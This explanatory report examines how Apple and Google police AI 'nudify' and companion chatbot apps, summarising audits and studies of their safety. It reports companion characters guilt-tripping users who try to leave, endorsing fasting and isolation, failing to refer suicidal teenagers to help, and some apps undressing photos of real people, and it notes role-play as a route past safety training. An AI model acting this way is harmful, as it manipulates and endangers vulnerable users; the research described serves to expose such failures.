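Claims Journal's *Instagram, Facebook Ran AI ‘Nudify’ Ads from China, NGO Says* (2026) reports a George Mason University survey of 557 American teenagers, more than half of whom said they had used "nudify" tools on a picture of themselves or somebody else. Chad Steel, who led the survey, said action by the app stores may have limited effect because many teenagers already reach the tools through websites or messaging apps.

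### Why chatbots are harder to review

Because a chatbot's replies vary, a short test can easily miss a fault that users run into every day. Suppose one in every 200 of a character's replies is forbidden. A reviewer who reads 20 replies has about a 10% chance of seeing a forbidden one. If the app's users receive 100,000 replies a day, they will see about 500 forbidden ones.

Something similar happened in the face-swap tests, even though an image filter is much simpler to check than a conversation. Sixteen apps blocked some of the nude swaps and allowed others. A reviewer who tried only the light-skinned woman would have seen 12 of the 16 apps block the swap, and might have concluded that their filters worked. Eight of the apps failed only with a dark-skinned man or only with a dark-skinned woman.

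User-made characters are also hard to police because most appear after the store has approved the app, so the store has to rely on the developer's moderation. Grace Brigham, a PhD student who has studied companion apps, told Indicator that the apps seem to rely mainly on reports from the people affected. That works badly when someone turns a classmate's photo into a private AI girlfriend, because the classmate may never find out.

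The April audit included a few companion apps, though the testers did not hold conversations with the characters. They made a Kindroid companion from a photograph of a woman and asked it for a topless selfie. The character refused but then sent a picture of herself in a bikini. The Tech Transparency Project considered this a breach of Google's rule against degrading people. Kindroid said its filter was "working exactly as designed" and that swimwear is not sexual content. Reasonable reviewers could side with either, which makes the rule hard to enforce consistently.

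Some failures have simpler explanations. An App Store search for "adult AI" returned Adult AI Chat, which also let users build a companion from anyone's photograph and make it a "lover". Its preset characters came with blurred pictures that users could unlock with in-app coins, and some of the characters looked like teenage or younger girls. Unless the developer added these characters after approval, a reviewer could have seen them by scrolling through the catalogue. The Tech Transparency Project left the app out of its count because it couldn't test whether the app would undress a real person, so the audit's totals miss at least one companion app that deserved a closer look.

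Age ratings fail for a different reason. The stores depend on developers' answers, and some developers don't know what their own apps can do. Masaki Matsushita, a developer in Tokyo, sold an iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, which ran on xAI's Grok model and was rated 16+. When testers asked it to show a woman topless, it did. Matsushita said "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the settings. The app now has a blander name and an 18+ rating.

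The old name makes his surprise a little hard to believe. But small firms do rent models they have barely tested, and they can answer the rating questionnaire wrongly without lying. AppleInsider's *Deepfake nonconsensual porn apps are advertising in the App Store* argues that Apple's reviewers should try to produce nudity with every app that edits photos or videos, rather than leaving outside researchers to find the problem. That test would take a few minutes per app for pictures. Testing a companion app would require long conversations with several characters, preferably repeated after each change of model, and Apple finishes most reviews within a day.

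### Do commissions discourage enforcement?

The Tech Transparency Project says Apple and Google profit directly from nudify apps because they take up to 30% of what users pay in the apps. In April it added that this income "may be why" the companies have been less than vigilant. Both companies also earn money from the ads.

The sums are small for companies that each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If customers paid the $117 million that AppMagic estimated for the January list, 30% of it would be about $35 million, shared between two companies over the whole life of 64 apps. Either company seems very unlikely to knowingly accept a scandal about undressing schoolgirls for that amount, and both removed dozens of the apps within days of receiving the list.

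Apple says that in 2025 it kept more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers and closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Apple earns no commission from apps it rejects, so these figures are evidence against the idea that it accepts any app that might make money.

Apple's figures don't show how reliable its review is. Apple doesn't say what counts as a safety issue, and the account closures cover fraud of every kind. More importantly, it doesn't estimate how many unsafe apps got through. If Apple caught 99% of them and rejected 150,000, it would still have missed about 1,500, far more than all the audits found on its store. So its review process could be very good and still have missed the dozens of nudify apps that people found by searching.

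A weaker version of the charge is more plausible. A store might check apps less strictly once it has approved them, because removing one that already sells subscriptions costs it regular income, while rejecting an unknown app costs it almost nothing. Daffalla and colleagues found that 56% of the apps with no filter required a purchase to use the face swap, compared with 30% of those that blocked every nude image. That pattern would fit this explanation, but only 30 apps were in the second group, and developers who charge money may differ in other ways. A proper test would compare how quickly a store removes high-earning and low-earning apps that break the same rule, but nobody appears to have published one.

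The commission can also push a store toward stricter enforcement. San Francisco's City Attorney argued that Apple and Google were "aiding and abetting" the trade in explicit deepfakes by taking a share of the sales, which makes that modest income a legal risk. Apple also has to live up to its own argument in antitrust cases, where, as 9to5Mac notes, it defended the commission partly by saying that the money pays for app review and makes the store safer.

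The stores' lax enforcement probably has less to do with their commission than with the effort of checking apps. Employees at Apple or Google could have searched for "nudify" in January, as the watchdog did. Apparently, either nobody had the job of doing so regularly, or whoever did wasn't testing the apps that came up.

### Do large firms get gentler treatment?

Grok, which is also built into Elon Musk's social network X, is the best case for comparison. Around the start of 2026, X users asked Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted, and some of the pictures showed minors. Daffalla and colleagues cite an estimated peak of 6,700 such images an hour. Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove both X and Grok from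 their stores.

The X and Grok apps both stayed in the stores. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, and later said it would stop Grok from putting real people in bikinis and other revealing clothes. In the same month, Apple removed 28 much less famous apps for producing similar pictures. When the Tech Transparency Project searched the App Store for "nudify" that January, Grok was the first result after an ad.

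Apple acted, but less visibly. It warned xAI that it would remove Grok if the images continued, and approved an updated version only after xAI added safeguards, according to IT之家's *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). By April, the Tech Transparency Project found that Grok's iPhone and Android apps both refused to undress the women in its test pictures.

Apple sometimes warns small developers too. It warned some of the firms on the January list instead of removing their apps, and in July it gave four of the eight face-swap apps a chance to fix their violations. But it removed many small apps outright, while Grok stayed on the store through a scandal that drew in regulators on two continents. Apple would very likely have removed a small app with the same record.

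There are defensible reasons for treating X differently from nudify apps. Removing X would have cut new users off from a social network that most people use for things other than nudifying images, while a nudify app has no other purpose. A warning may also achieve more than a removal, because Apple's threat led xAI to change what Grok would do for people who already had the app.

Popularity alone doesn't seem to offer protection. Daffalla and colleagues expected that widely used apps might be safer because they get more scrutiny, or that unsafe apps might attract more users, but they found no significant relationship between popularity and safety. Reface, the most popular app in their tests, failed with the dark-skinned man on both stores. Its lawyer told the Tech Transparency Project that Google had investigated Reface after the January report and found it "in full compliance". Apple removed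 Talkie, which belongs to a publicly traded company.

For small companion firms, the more important lesson from Grok may be about model suppliers. Apple could press xAI over the Grok app because the app was in its store, but it didn't have that leverage over the model xAI sells other developers access to. In the same round of tests, Grok's own app refused to undress anyone in a picture, but Matsushita's small chat app sent the request to xAI's model and got the undressed image back.

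## How safe are the smaller apps that the stores accept?

Companion apps respond to users in crisis much worse, on average, than the larger labs' chatbots do. Three research teams gave both kinds of chatbot the same prompts and found a wide gap, although xAI's Grok did about as badly as Replika in the newest test. Other researchers tested apps from the stores and found explicit messages, obscured prices and characters that plead with users to stay. Most of this evidence is about well-known apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and very little is about the thousands of obscure ones.

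### Design that keeps people chatting and paying

Rauh and colleagues looked at how companion apps treat a new customer. From a list of more than 130 apps, they chose the five with the most users that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise their characters. In November 2025, a researcher went through each one on an Android phone in three stages:

- signing up and creating a character;
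- trying every feature available without paying, and sending a few messages;
- buying in-app currency and a subscription, trying the paid features, following the steps to cancel, and returning after 4 hours and after 25.

For the second and third stages, two researchers independently annotated each app. They marked every case of manipulative design, meaning an interface that slants choices or controls information to benefit the company at the user's expense. They also marked sexualised content and places where the app presented its character as human.

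| App | Manipulative design | Character presented as human | Sexualised content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 50 | 51 | 0 |
| Nomi | 37 | 25 | 2 |
| HiWaifu | 35 | 19 | 2 |
| Linky | 34 | 18 | 24 |
| Paradot | 31 | 58 | 4 |

The manipulative design column combines 87 cases of hidden or misleading information with 100 of slanted choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. The researchers recorded another 89 cases that fit neither group, and they disagreed about those more often.

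Much of the manipulation was about money. Paradot indicated that the character was forming memories, then showed an upgrade prompt when the user tried to look at them. Linky put its daily reward on the subscription screen, so anyone collecting it saw the prices again. HiWaifu played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat.

Replika had the most manipulative design but no sexualised content, so a store reviewer who looked mainly for sex would approve it. The same reviewer would reject Linky, which had three-quarters of the sexualised content.

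The counts are only a rough guide to how manipulative each app is. Annotators have more to mark in an app with more screens, and a small X button counts as much as a misleading claim about what a subscription includes. But Google Play reviews pointed to similar differences between the apps. The researchers tested only Android versions, as a new user who said he was a man looking for female characters. Other users might see something different.

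The apps' legal documents gave users little protection. Linky's and Nomi's documents allowed them to use personal data for "any purpose", which conflicts with European privacy law. HiWaifu's documents were unclear about whether it shared messages with other companies. All five apps' terms implied that users were responsible for their own safety and for what the characters wrote. Every app except Replika could change its terms immediately without notice.

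When the researcher told the characters that he was about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how common such replies are in six popular apps from Google Play: PolyBuzz, Character.AI, Talkie, Chai, Replika and the wellness app Flourish. In each conversation, the user and the character exchanged four pairs of messages before the user said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the character tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or offering a selfie.

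OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the users' messages in what the paper's abstract calls "real farewells". Someone who has talked to the same character for months might get a different reply. Many people also leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations with real people, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of chats, and more often in longer ones.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The same replies made people more likely to say they would abandon the app, so a firm that gains a few minutes of use this way may lose the customer.

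Brigham and colleagues found that two of 30 apps showed a pleading message on the screen when the user tried to leave a chat, suggesting that leaving would be "cruel" to the companion. A developer must have put that screen there, whereas a plea from a character might come from the model's training without the developer choosing it. Twelve of the 30 apps had levels that users could climb, and three gave users in-app currency for time in the app.

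### Age checks and sexual content

Brigham and colleagues' walk-through is the best evidence on less popular apps. They sampled 30 of the 489 companion apps they had found in the two stores: the ten with the most reviews, ten at random from the rest of the top 10%, and ten at random from the remaining 90%. The sample included Grok. In December 2025, one researcher tried each app without paying and sent its character the same nine messages.

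| Safeguard | Ten most-reviewed apps | Ten from the rest of the top 10% | Ten from the other 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-rated apps that never asked the user's age | 0 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 8 |
| Apps with their own parental controls | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Apps whose terms direct users in crisis to help | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The most popular apps had more of these safeguards, perhaps because their makers have more money or get more attention from reporters and regulators. The samples are small, and the researchers could find working terms of service for only 18 of the 30 apps. Someone in distress is also unlikely to read the terms of service, so a crisis line listed there is of little use.

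Most apps that asked about age accepted whatever the user typed or ticked. Character.AI and Jupi AI offered optional age checks by outside companies. Talkie Lab had a "Teenager Mode" that turned off image generation and stopped users from searching for, creating or sharing companions.

The popular apps were not consistently better on sexual content. Chai, one of the ten most reviewed apps, was the only one whose character sent a sexually explicit message. On the iPhone, a character with no sexual traits tried to send explicit material in reply to "Hi", and the app asked for the user's age before showing it. On Android, the same thing happened after the researcher wrote "Tell me something sexy". Two less popular apps showed nude companions unprompted and for free.

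Linky went further in the test by Rauh and colleagues, where its users received messages offering nude pictures and describing sexual acts. The researchers could not always tell whether a person or an AI had written them. The app sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens.

Photographs of real people are another risk. Fourteen of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined could base a companion's appearance on an uploaded photo. Five of these also let users control the companion's body or clothing in new images, or offered nude or "spicy" ones. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try to make sexual images of a real person, so they do not know which apps would have refused.

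### What Replika tells people in trouble

Juneja and Lomidze tested how Replika responds to vulnerable users. They wrote nine fictional people. Eight were male and female versions of a person with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships.

AI models drafted several descriptions of each simulated user, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then played the user, while a second program checked every message and sent it back for rewriting if it was out of character. To test whether the portrayal was convincing, the researchers had Gemini fill in standard questionnaires for conditions such as depression and anxiety, and its scores fell in the severe or clinical range. Each simulated user talked to Replika about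 their childhood, work and friends for some time before raising risky topics, because these apps can behave differently on a new account.

Replika gave 1,674 replies across 25 scenarios, and 15.2% of them were harmful. The rate was highest for users with eating disorders, at 26.6%. About 91% of all replies supported or echoed what the user had said, and only 1.4% refused or set a limit. When one user felt guilty about eating and planned to eat nothing the next day, Replika replied that it would support the plan "no matter what".

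| Scenario | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Making up for eating, for example by fasting | 62.5% |
| Drinking or drugs to cope with trauma | 56.2% |
| Risky sexual role-play | 48.6% |
| Withdrawing from other people | 46.9% |
| Self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |

Replika did best on suicide, where the danger is easiest to recognise, and much worse when a friendly reply could do harm. It told a depressed user who was withdrawing from people, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you," which might seem sweet out of context.

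Each scenario lasted at most 15 turns per simulated user, so most of these percentages are based on about 30 replies or fewer. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify replies as harmful or harmless, and its labels matched theirs on 86.8% of the 250 replies they checked by hand. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because if 15% of the replies were harmful, a program that called all of them harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. The researchers also chose topics because they were risky, so 15.2% is not the rate of harmful replies in ordinary use.

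When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, 35.7% of 1,586 replies were harmful. Even these two leading companion apps differed by about 20 percentage points.

Indirect language seems to be a wider problem. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* reports a small test of ten bots with simulated troubled teenagers. All ten responded at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence. But three, including both companion bots, supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the teenagers' harmful proposals, compared with 25% for the eight bots that played therapists.

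Some users say Replika has helped them. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users reported that their suicidal thoughts had stopped. Tests with simulated users can reveal dangerous replies, but they can't measure how often a companion improves a lonely person's life.

### The same prompts for companion apps and the labs' chatbots

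In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) posed as teenagers with three problems: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. They tested 15 companion chatbots and ten general assistants once on each problem. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

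| Response | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically appropriate | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific service | 11% | 73% |
| Rated highest for empathy | 42% | 93% |

The companion chatbots did worse than the general assistants even on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. Many were fairly small, with a median of 1.8 million visits a month, compared with 152 million for the assistants. Brewster and colleagues left out pornographic services, so companion apps as a whole might have done worse still. But they chose the chatbots by web traffic, so some may not have been in either app store.

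The largest crisis test, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), compared Replika and Character.AI with four general chatbots. Most of the team work for Singapore's media regulator. The researchers used Google's Gemma model to play six suicidal people, including a 13-year-old girl and a 17-year-old boy. In half the conversations the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, and in the other half they were planning to act. On Character.AI, the team tested three characters: a friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader.

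Each of the 960 conversations had 20 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked harmful behaviour such as discouraging professional help, making death sound attractive or shaming the user. One reply could receive several marks.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful marks | Average marks per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17 |
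| Character.AI, friend | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1 |

The therapist character had the highest share of seriously harmful conversations, and a user in trouble might well choose it. When the simulated person was planning suicide, the companion apps referred them to crisis help in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 96.7% for the general chatbots. At the planning stage, the companion apps averaged 16 harmful marks with the teenage girl and 18 with the teenage boy, while the general chatbots averaged about six and five.

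GPT-5.5 and Claude were far from perfect, since each received at least one mark in nearly half of its conversations. The judge, GPT-5.4, is also an OpenAI model, which could have helped GPT-5.5. Liao and colleagues asked six experts to approve the definitions of harm, but that doesn't test whether GPT-5.4 applied them correctly. The simulated users also spoke in ways typical of Singapore, which might have confused some chatbots more than others. Still, these problems don't easily explain a gap between 10% and more than 76%.

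*Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* (Wei, Zhang and Tyson, 2025) covered many more services but tested each one less realistically. The researchers put 5,000 dangerous questions, on subjects from fraud to hate speech, to characters on 16 popular websites, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. On each site, they divided the questions among 100 popular characters, then again among 100 randomly chosen ones. On average, the characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models.

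Many of these sites host material the App Store would reject, so their average may overstate how unsafe store-listed apps are. Wei and colleagues excluded unsafe answers to questions about adult content if they came from characters the site expected to be explicit. Characters that were supposed to avoid explicit content still failed 46% of those questions.

The comparison is also a little unfair, because the general models answered without a persona while the others played characters, some of them villains. Role-play is a well-known way to get a model past its safety training. A fairer test would give the labs' models the same characters to play. *CompanionSafe* (2026) evaluated ten language models as companions and found that even those with strong safety remained prone to controlling, manipulative or unfaithful behaviour. A small firm can therefore rent a well-trained model and still end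 up with a controlling companion.

The same model can also become less safe during a conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) covers 18 chatbots, accessed the way developers access a model they rent. When a simulated teenager objected to an answer, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. Companion apps may be especially prone to this because their characters mostly go along with the user.

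### Are the small apps more alike than the labs?

The small companion websites that Wei and colleagues tested varied widely, from about 39% unsafe answers at LoveScape to 80% at Joyland. That 41-point spread is smaller than the 47-point gap between the companion sites' average and the general models' average. Even LoveScape gave a larger share of unsafe answers than any of the general models, which all stayed below 25%.

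Liao and colleagues' results show a similar gap of about 49 points between the groups, but the widest differences are among the labs. Claude and Grok are more than 70 points apart, while Replika and the three Character.AI characters are within 16 points of one another. The test included only two companion products, so the small firms' apparent similarity could easily be chance.

Safe Space Alliance's *Conversational AI Agent Safety Rating (CAASR) Report 2025* (2025) also gave Grok a low safety score, 32%. Friendship apps for adults averaged 39% and general chatbots 47%.

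This complicates any test of whether small apps are catching up with the larger labs on safety. A small firm that made its app as safe as Grok would have caught up with one of those labs, but the app would be hardly any safer for a suicidal teenager. GPT-5.5 or Claude would be a more useful target.

A chatbot can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe enough for children. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) judged Character.AI, Nomi and Replika unacceptable risks for under-18s. In 2026, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute reached the same verdict on ChatGPT, even with its new teen protections.

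### Which of these harms break a store rule?

The table sorts the harms by whether the stores' written rules on content and age cover them. "Partly" means a general rule might apply but does not mention the harm.

| Harm found in the tests | Apple forbids it | Google forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit sexual messages | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | Yes | Yes |
| Encouraging suicide or self-harm | Partly | Yes |
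| Encouraging an eating disorder | Partly | Yes |
| Failing to refer a suicidal user to help | No | No |
| Telling a user that they need nobody else | No | No |
| Pleading with a user not to leave | No | No |
| Levels and rewards for spending time in the app | No | No |
| An adult-rated app that never asks the user's age | No | No |

Linky's explicit messages should have been easy to catch, so this was a failure of enforcement. If Google applied its self-harm rule strictly, it would also have grounds to act against Replika and Character.AI over some of their replies in Liao and colleagues' test.

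Stricter enforcement would not address the harms in the lower half of the table. These include failing to refer suicidal users to help, one of the areas where the companion apps and the general chatbots differed most.

Store rules may prohibit some of the money tricks but not others. Both stores expect developers to describe subscriptions honestly, so hiding what a subscription includes may break a rule, but a big "subscribe" button beside a small X is probably allowed.

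### Why one audit cannot show that a rule worked

A single audit measures how an app behaves at one time, so it can't show whether the app was better or worse before a rule changed. Rauh and colleagues tested their five apps in November 2025, the month Apple added rules on age limits for creator content and consent for third-party AI, and they had no earlier test for comparison. Liao and colleagues worked between May and July 2026, and Apple revised its guidelines partway through. All the tests of store apps described here predate Apple's November 2026 rule on romantic companions.

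Two audits of Replika by different teams don't show whether the app has become more dangerous. Juneja and Lomidze found no harmful replies to a simulated user with active suicidal thoughts, while a later paper by Liao and colleagues reported an average of 18 marks for harm per conversation when the simulated user was planning suicide. The teams used different simulated users, definitions of harm and AI judges. One of the most common marks in the second audit was for taking the place of professional care, which the first team may not have counted as harm. Luka, Replika's developer, may also have changed the model between the audits.

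Even repeating the same test a year later could mislead, because language models improve for reasons unrelated to the stores. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of the research, reports that newer chatbots respond much better than earlier versions when young users say explicitly that they want to die. A companion app might score better on the second test simply because its supplier released a better model.

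General chatbots can serve as a comparison group. Suppose the share of seriously harmful conversations fell from 80% to 60% in companion apps after a new store rule, and from 35% to 15% in general chatbots that the rule did not affect. The equal 20-point drops would suggest that better models were responsible. If the general chatbots had stayed at 35%, the rule would be a more plausible cause.

Removals can also improve the average without any firm changing its app. If four apps give harmful replies 20% of the time and a fifth does so 70% of the time, the average is 30%. Once the store removes the fifth, the average falls to 20%. The store's customers are somewhat safer, but to learn whether firms are making their apps safer, researchers would need to follow the same apps over time, including the ones that leave the store.

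For the most informative test, researchers would run the same conversations on each firm's iPhone app, Android app and website, before and after one store changed a rule. They would have to repeat each conversation many times because a chatbot's replies vary.

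## Do companion apps gain customers by allowing more?

Some companion apps attract customers by allowing more than their rivals, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Small developers openly recruit people who have left stricter services, and Replika's users protested for weeks when its owner removed a sexual feature. There is much less evidence about where unhappy users go. Sexual companion sites draw many visitors, who seldom return. App stores can also remove an app for its looser limits, and that loss may or may not outweigh the extra sales.

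### How firms advertise looser limits

The App Store listing for *AI Girlfriend*, whose full name ends in "Spicy Chat", invites customers to keep things "romantic, exciting, or even a little NSFW". NSFW ("not safe for work") usually means sexual. Apple allows some sexual content in apps for adults, so the developer may not be breaking any rule, but it evidently expects people to choose its app partly for what the character is allowed to do.

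Other developers save their bolder promises for ads, which a store's reviewer is less likely to see. Kromix, the deepfake app that Apple removed after reporters asked about it, called itself an "AI image styler" in the App Store. The voice-over in its Facebook and Instagram ads promised "no restrictions", according to KNTS in *Apple pulls an AI “nudify” app after Meta ran ads for it*. A companion firm could do the same.

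The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) gives frank accounts of companion app developers. Dennis Colley, who launched a companion site called HereHaven from Canada in January, told the Bureau, "People are leaving Character.AI. I'm totally trying to capitalise on it." He said his core users were roughly 16 to 25 years old. In Paris, Noé Campo promotes his one-man site, Seewa AI, on Discord and keeps a list of more than 40 Reddit pages to post on. Minh Luong, in London, built OpenCharacter so that users could plug in their own language models, including ones without safety guardrails that would "pretty much say anything".

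Their results differ widely, so weak limits alone do not bring in many users. Luong says OpenCharacter has 100,000 users, and that he got the first 10,000 by commenting on Reddit and paying a handful of TikTok influencers. Seewa AI had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in subscriptions when Campo gave his interview, a few months after the app launched.

These developers mostly charge for more conversation rather than more explicit conversation. Lax entry rules may help such a site find its first users, but it makes its money by keeping them talking. HereHaven's paying users get longer replies and can run several chats with the same character at once. Campo allows ten free messages a day, and it built a system that emails people who have stopped chatting, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

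Explicit content does sell on some larger sites. Qian and colleagues found that many platforms, especially the sexual ones, reserve it for subscribers. Their scan, which used web traffic from January to March 2025, also allows a rough comparison between romantic or sexual sites and "mixed-use" ones, which combine at least two of romance, emotional support and practical help:

| | Romantic and sexual sites | Mixed-use sites |
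|---|---|---|
| Visitors a month | 29 million | 13 million |
| Visits per person a month | 3 | 16 |
| Minutes per visit | 5 | 6 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 87 million visits a month for the romantic and sexual sites and 208 million for the mixed-use ones. The sexual sites were better at attracting people but much worse at keeping them. In Britain, traffic to the established mixed-use sites was growing by about 25% a month, while traffic to the romantic and sexual ones was roughly flat. Qian and colleagues suspect that people didn't return to the sexual sites because the sites were not very good. If so, people may return more often as the technology improves.

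The comparison suggests that users get bored with a companion that only flirts, but it doesn't cleanly separate strict firms from permissive ones, because a mixed-use site can allow sexual chat too. Revenue would be a better measure than visits, but Qian and colleagues could find it for only about 4% of the romantic and sexual companies.

### Replika's change of mind in 2023

In early February 2023, Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, without warning them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change to outside regulatory or legal pressure, so the case doesn't test what app stores can do. It is still the best-documented case of a companion firm suddenly allowing less.

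For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Reddit communities about Replika in January and February 2023. They split the posts at February 3 and used software to classify the mood of each one.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts a day | 93 | 374 |
| Positive posts a day | 24 | 60 |
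| Negative posts a day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts containing the word "refund" | 3 | 321 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 | 63 |

The anger lasted for most of the month. Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022, or around another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of the feature is a very likely cause. The researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled sad and found that 60 linked the sadness to changes in the writer's Replika. Some of the extra posts labelled positive contained sarcasm, nostalgia or tips for getting round the filter.

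The jump in refund posts is weak evidence of lost revenue, because the word appeared in only 3.3% of posts after the change and a person can write about refunds without asking for one. De Freitas and colleagues had no figures for cancellations or sales. People who post in a Replika community are also likely to be more devoted to the app than the average customer.

A different protest on Reddit gives some idea of how often people who threaten to leave actually do. In July 2023, Reddit's new policies forced several independent apps for reading the site to close. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) followed their users and found that 22% left Reddit afterwards. Among those who had publicly threatened to leave, about 45% did, which is roughly twice the overall rate but still less than half. Replika's users might have been more likely to leave, since they had lost part of the product itself, or less likely,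 since they could not take their companion with them.

In a survey by De Freitas and colleagues, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to a close friend. Users this attached may be furious about a restriction and still refuse to leave. Others try to take the relationship elsewhere. When the companion service Soulmate shut down, many of the 58 users in a study that Do and colleagues describe tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

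It is also unclear how much of the anger was about sex. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a later version of the research, which covered 54,861 posts and added the launch of GPT-5 in 2025. Users responded to both events with more negative posts, talk of loss and requests to have the old version back, although GPT-5 brought a new model rather than a ban on erotic chat. In one of the earlier experiments, companion users who imagined an update that only made their AI better at understanding language reported slightly more mourning than people who imagined no change (21 against 14 on a 100-point scale).

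A firm that tightens its limits may lose customers partly because it has changed a companion they knew. A firm that was strict from the start would avoid that reaction, but it might never have attracted the same people.

On March 24, 2023, seven weeks after removing erotic role-play, Luka restored it for users who had joined before February 1. The stricter rule still applied to newer users, who had never known anything else. Luka apparently valued its existing customers more than a consistent rule.

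Restoring a feature may not repair all the damage. In another experiment, 320 companion users imagined either that an update had made their AI cold towards them or that nothing had changed. Those who imagined a cold companion scored 51 out of 100 for mourning if they could not return to the old version, and 39 if they could. Those who imagined no change, with no mention of going back, scored 8.

After both decisions, Replika was still among the five largest apps of its type in November 2025, when Rauh and colleagues found no sexualised content in it. A companion app can evidently stay popular without showing new users sexual content. But Replika's character still went along with risky sexual role-play in Juneja and Lomidze's test, so the app had not become strict.

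### Where did Character.AI's teenagers go?

No public data seem to show where teenagers went after Character.AI barred them from open-ended chat. The company announced the change on October 29, 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. It first limited under-18s to two hours a day, then began cutting off their open-ended chats on November 25.

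Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the service had about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than 10% gave an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. That is fewer than 2 million declared minors. The true number was probably higher, since children who wanted the adult version had a reason to lie about their age. Anand expected to lose some of them, saying "Some users will churn," as quoted in Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*.

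Character.AI's website was getting about 184 million visits a month when the ban began, according to Similarweb figures that Jones cites in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. A later count could show whether traffic fell, but not whether the missing visitors were minors or which rival they chose. Web traffic figures also exclude the phone app, which many teenagers used.

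The best available evidence comes from the rivals. The Bureau found Reddit threads where many teenagers asked for alternatives and small developers replied. Luong said OpenCharacter's users came from Character.AI communities "almost immediately". But the Bureau gives no dates for OpenCharacter's growth, so some of those users may have arrived before the ban. Even if all 100,000 users had been barred teenagers, they would be about 5% of 2 million.

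Some teenagers probably never left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that it is easy to sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still gain access. A 15-year-old with an adult account would have little need for a less restrictive app.

Others may have stopped using companions or moved to ChatGPT. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025) analyses a Reddit community for people with AI partners. ChatGPT was the companion in 36.7% of cases and Character.AI in only 2.6%. Just 2.9% mentioned switching platforms. The community is not a sample of teenagers, the research came out before the ban, and people don't always mention apps they have left. Still, customers don't seem to be constantly switching apps to find the weakest filter.

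People who ask for an alternative may not switch to one, either. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), which concerns political and other controversial communities, distinguishes talk about a rival platform from talk about moving there, because naming an alternative doesn't prove that anyone moved. A thread titled "Where should we go now?" could have 500 replies and produce 20 new customers.

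Teenagers' reasons for using companion apps also matter, because an app can have looser rules about age without having looser rules about sex. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users supported stronger protection for minors but objected to a total ban. One wrote that many teenagers use the apps "for comfort, creativity, and getting through hard moments". A teenager like that may want any companion app that will accept them, but the apps most willing to accept a 15-year-old are often careless about other things.

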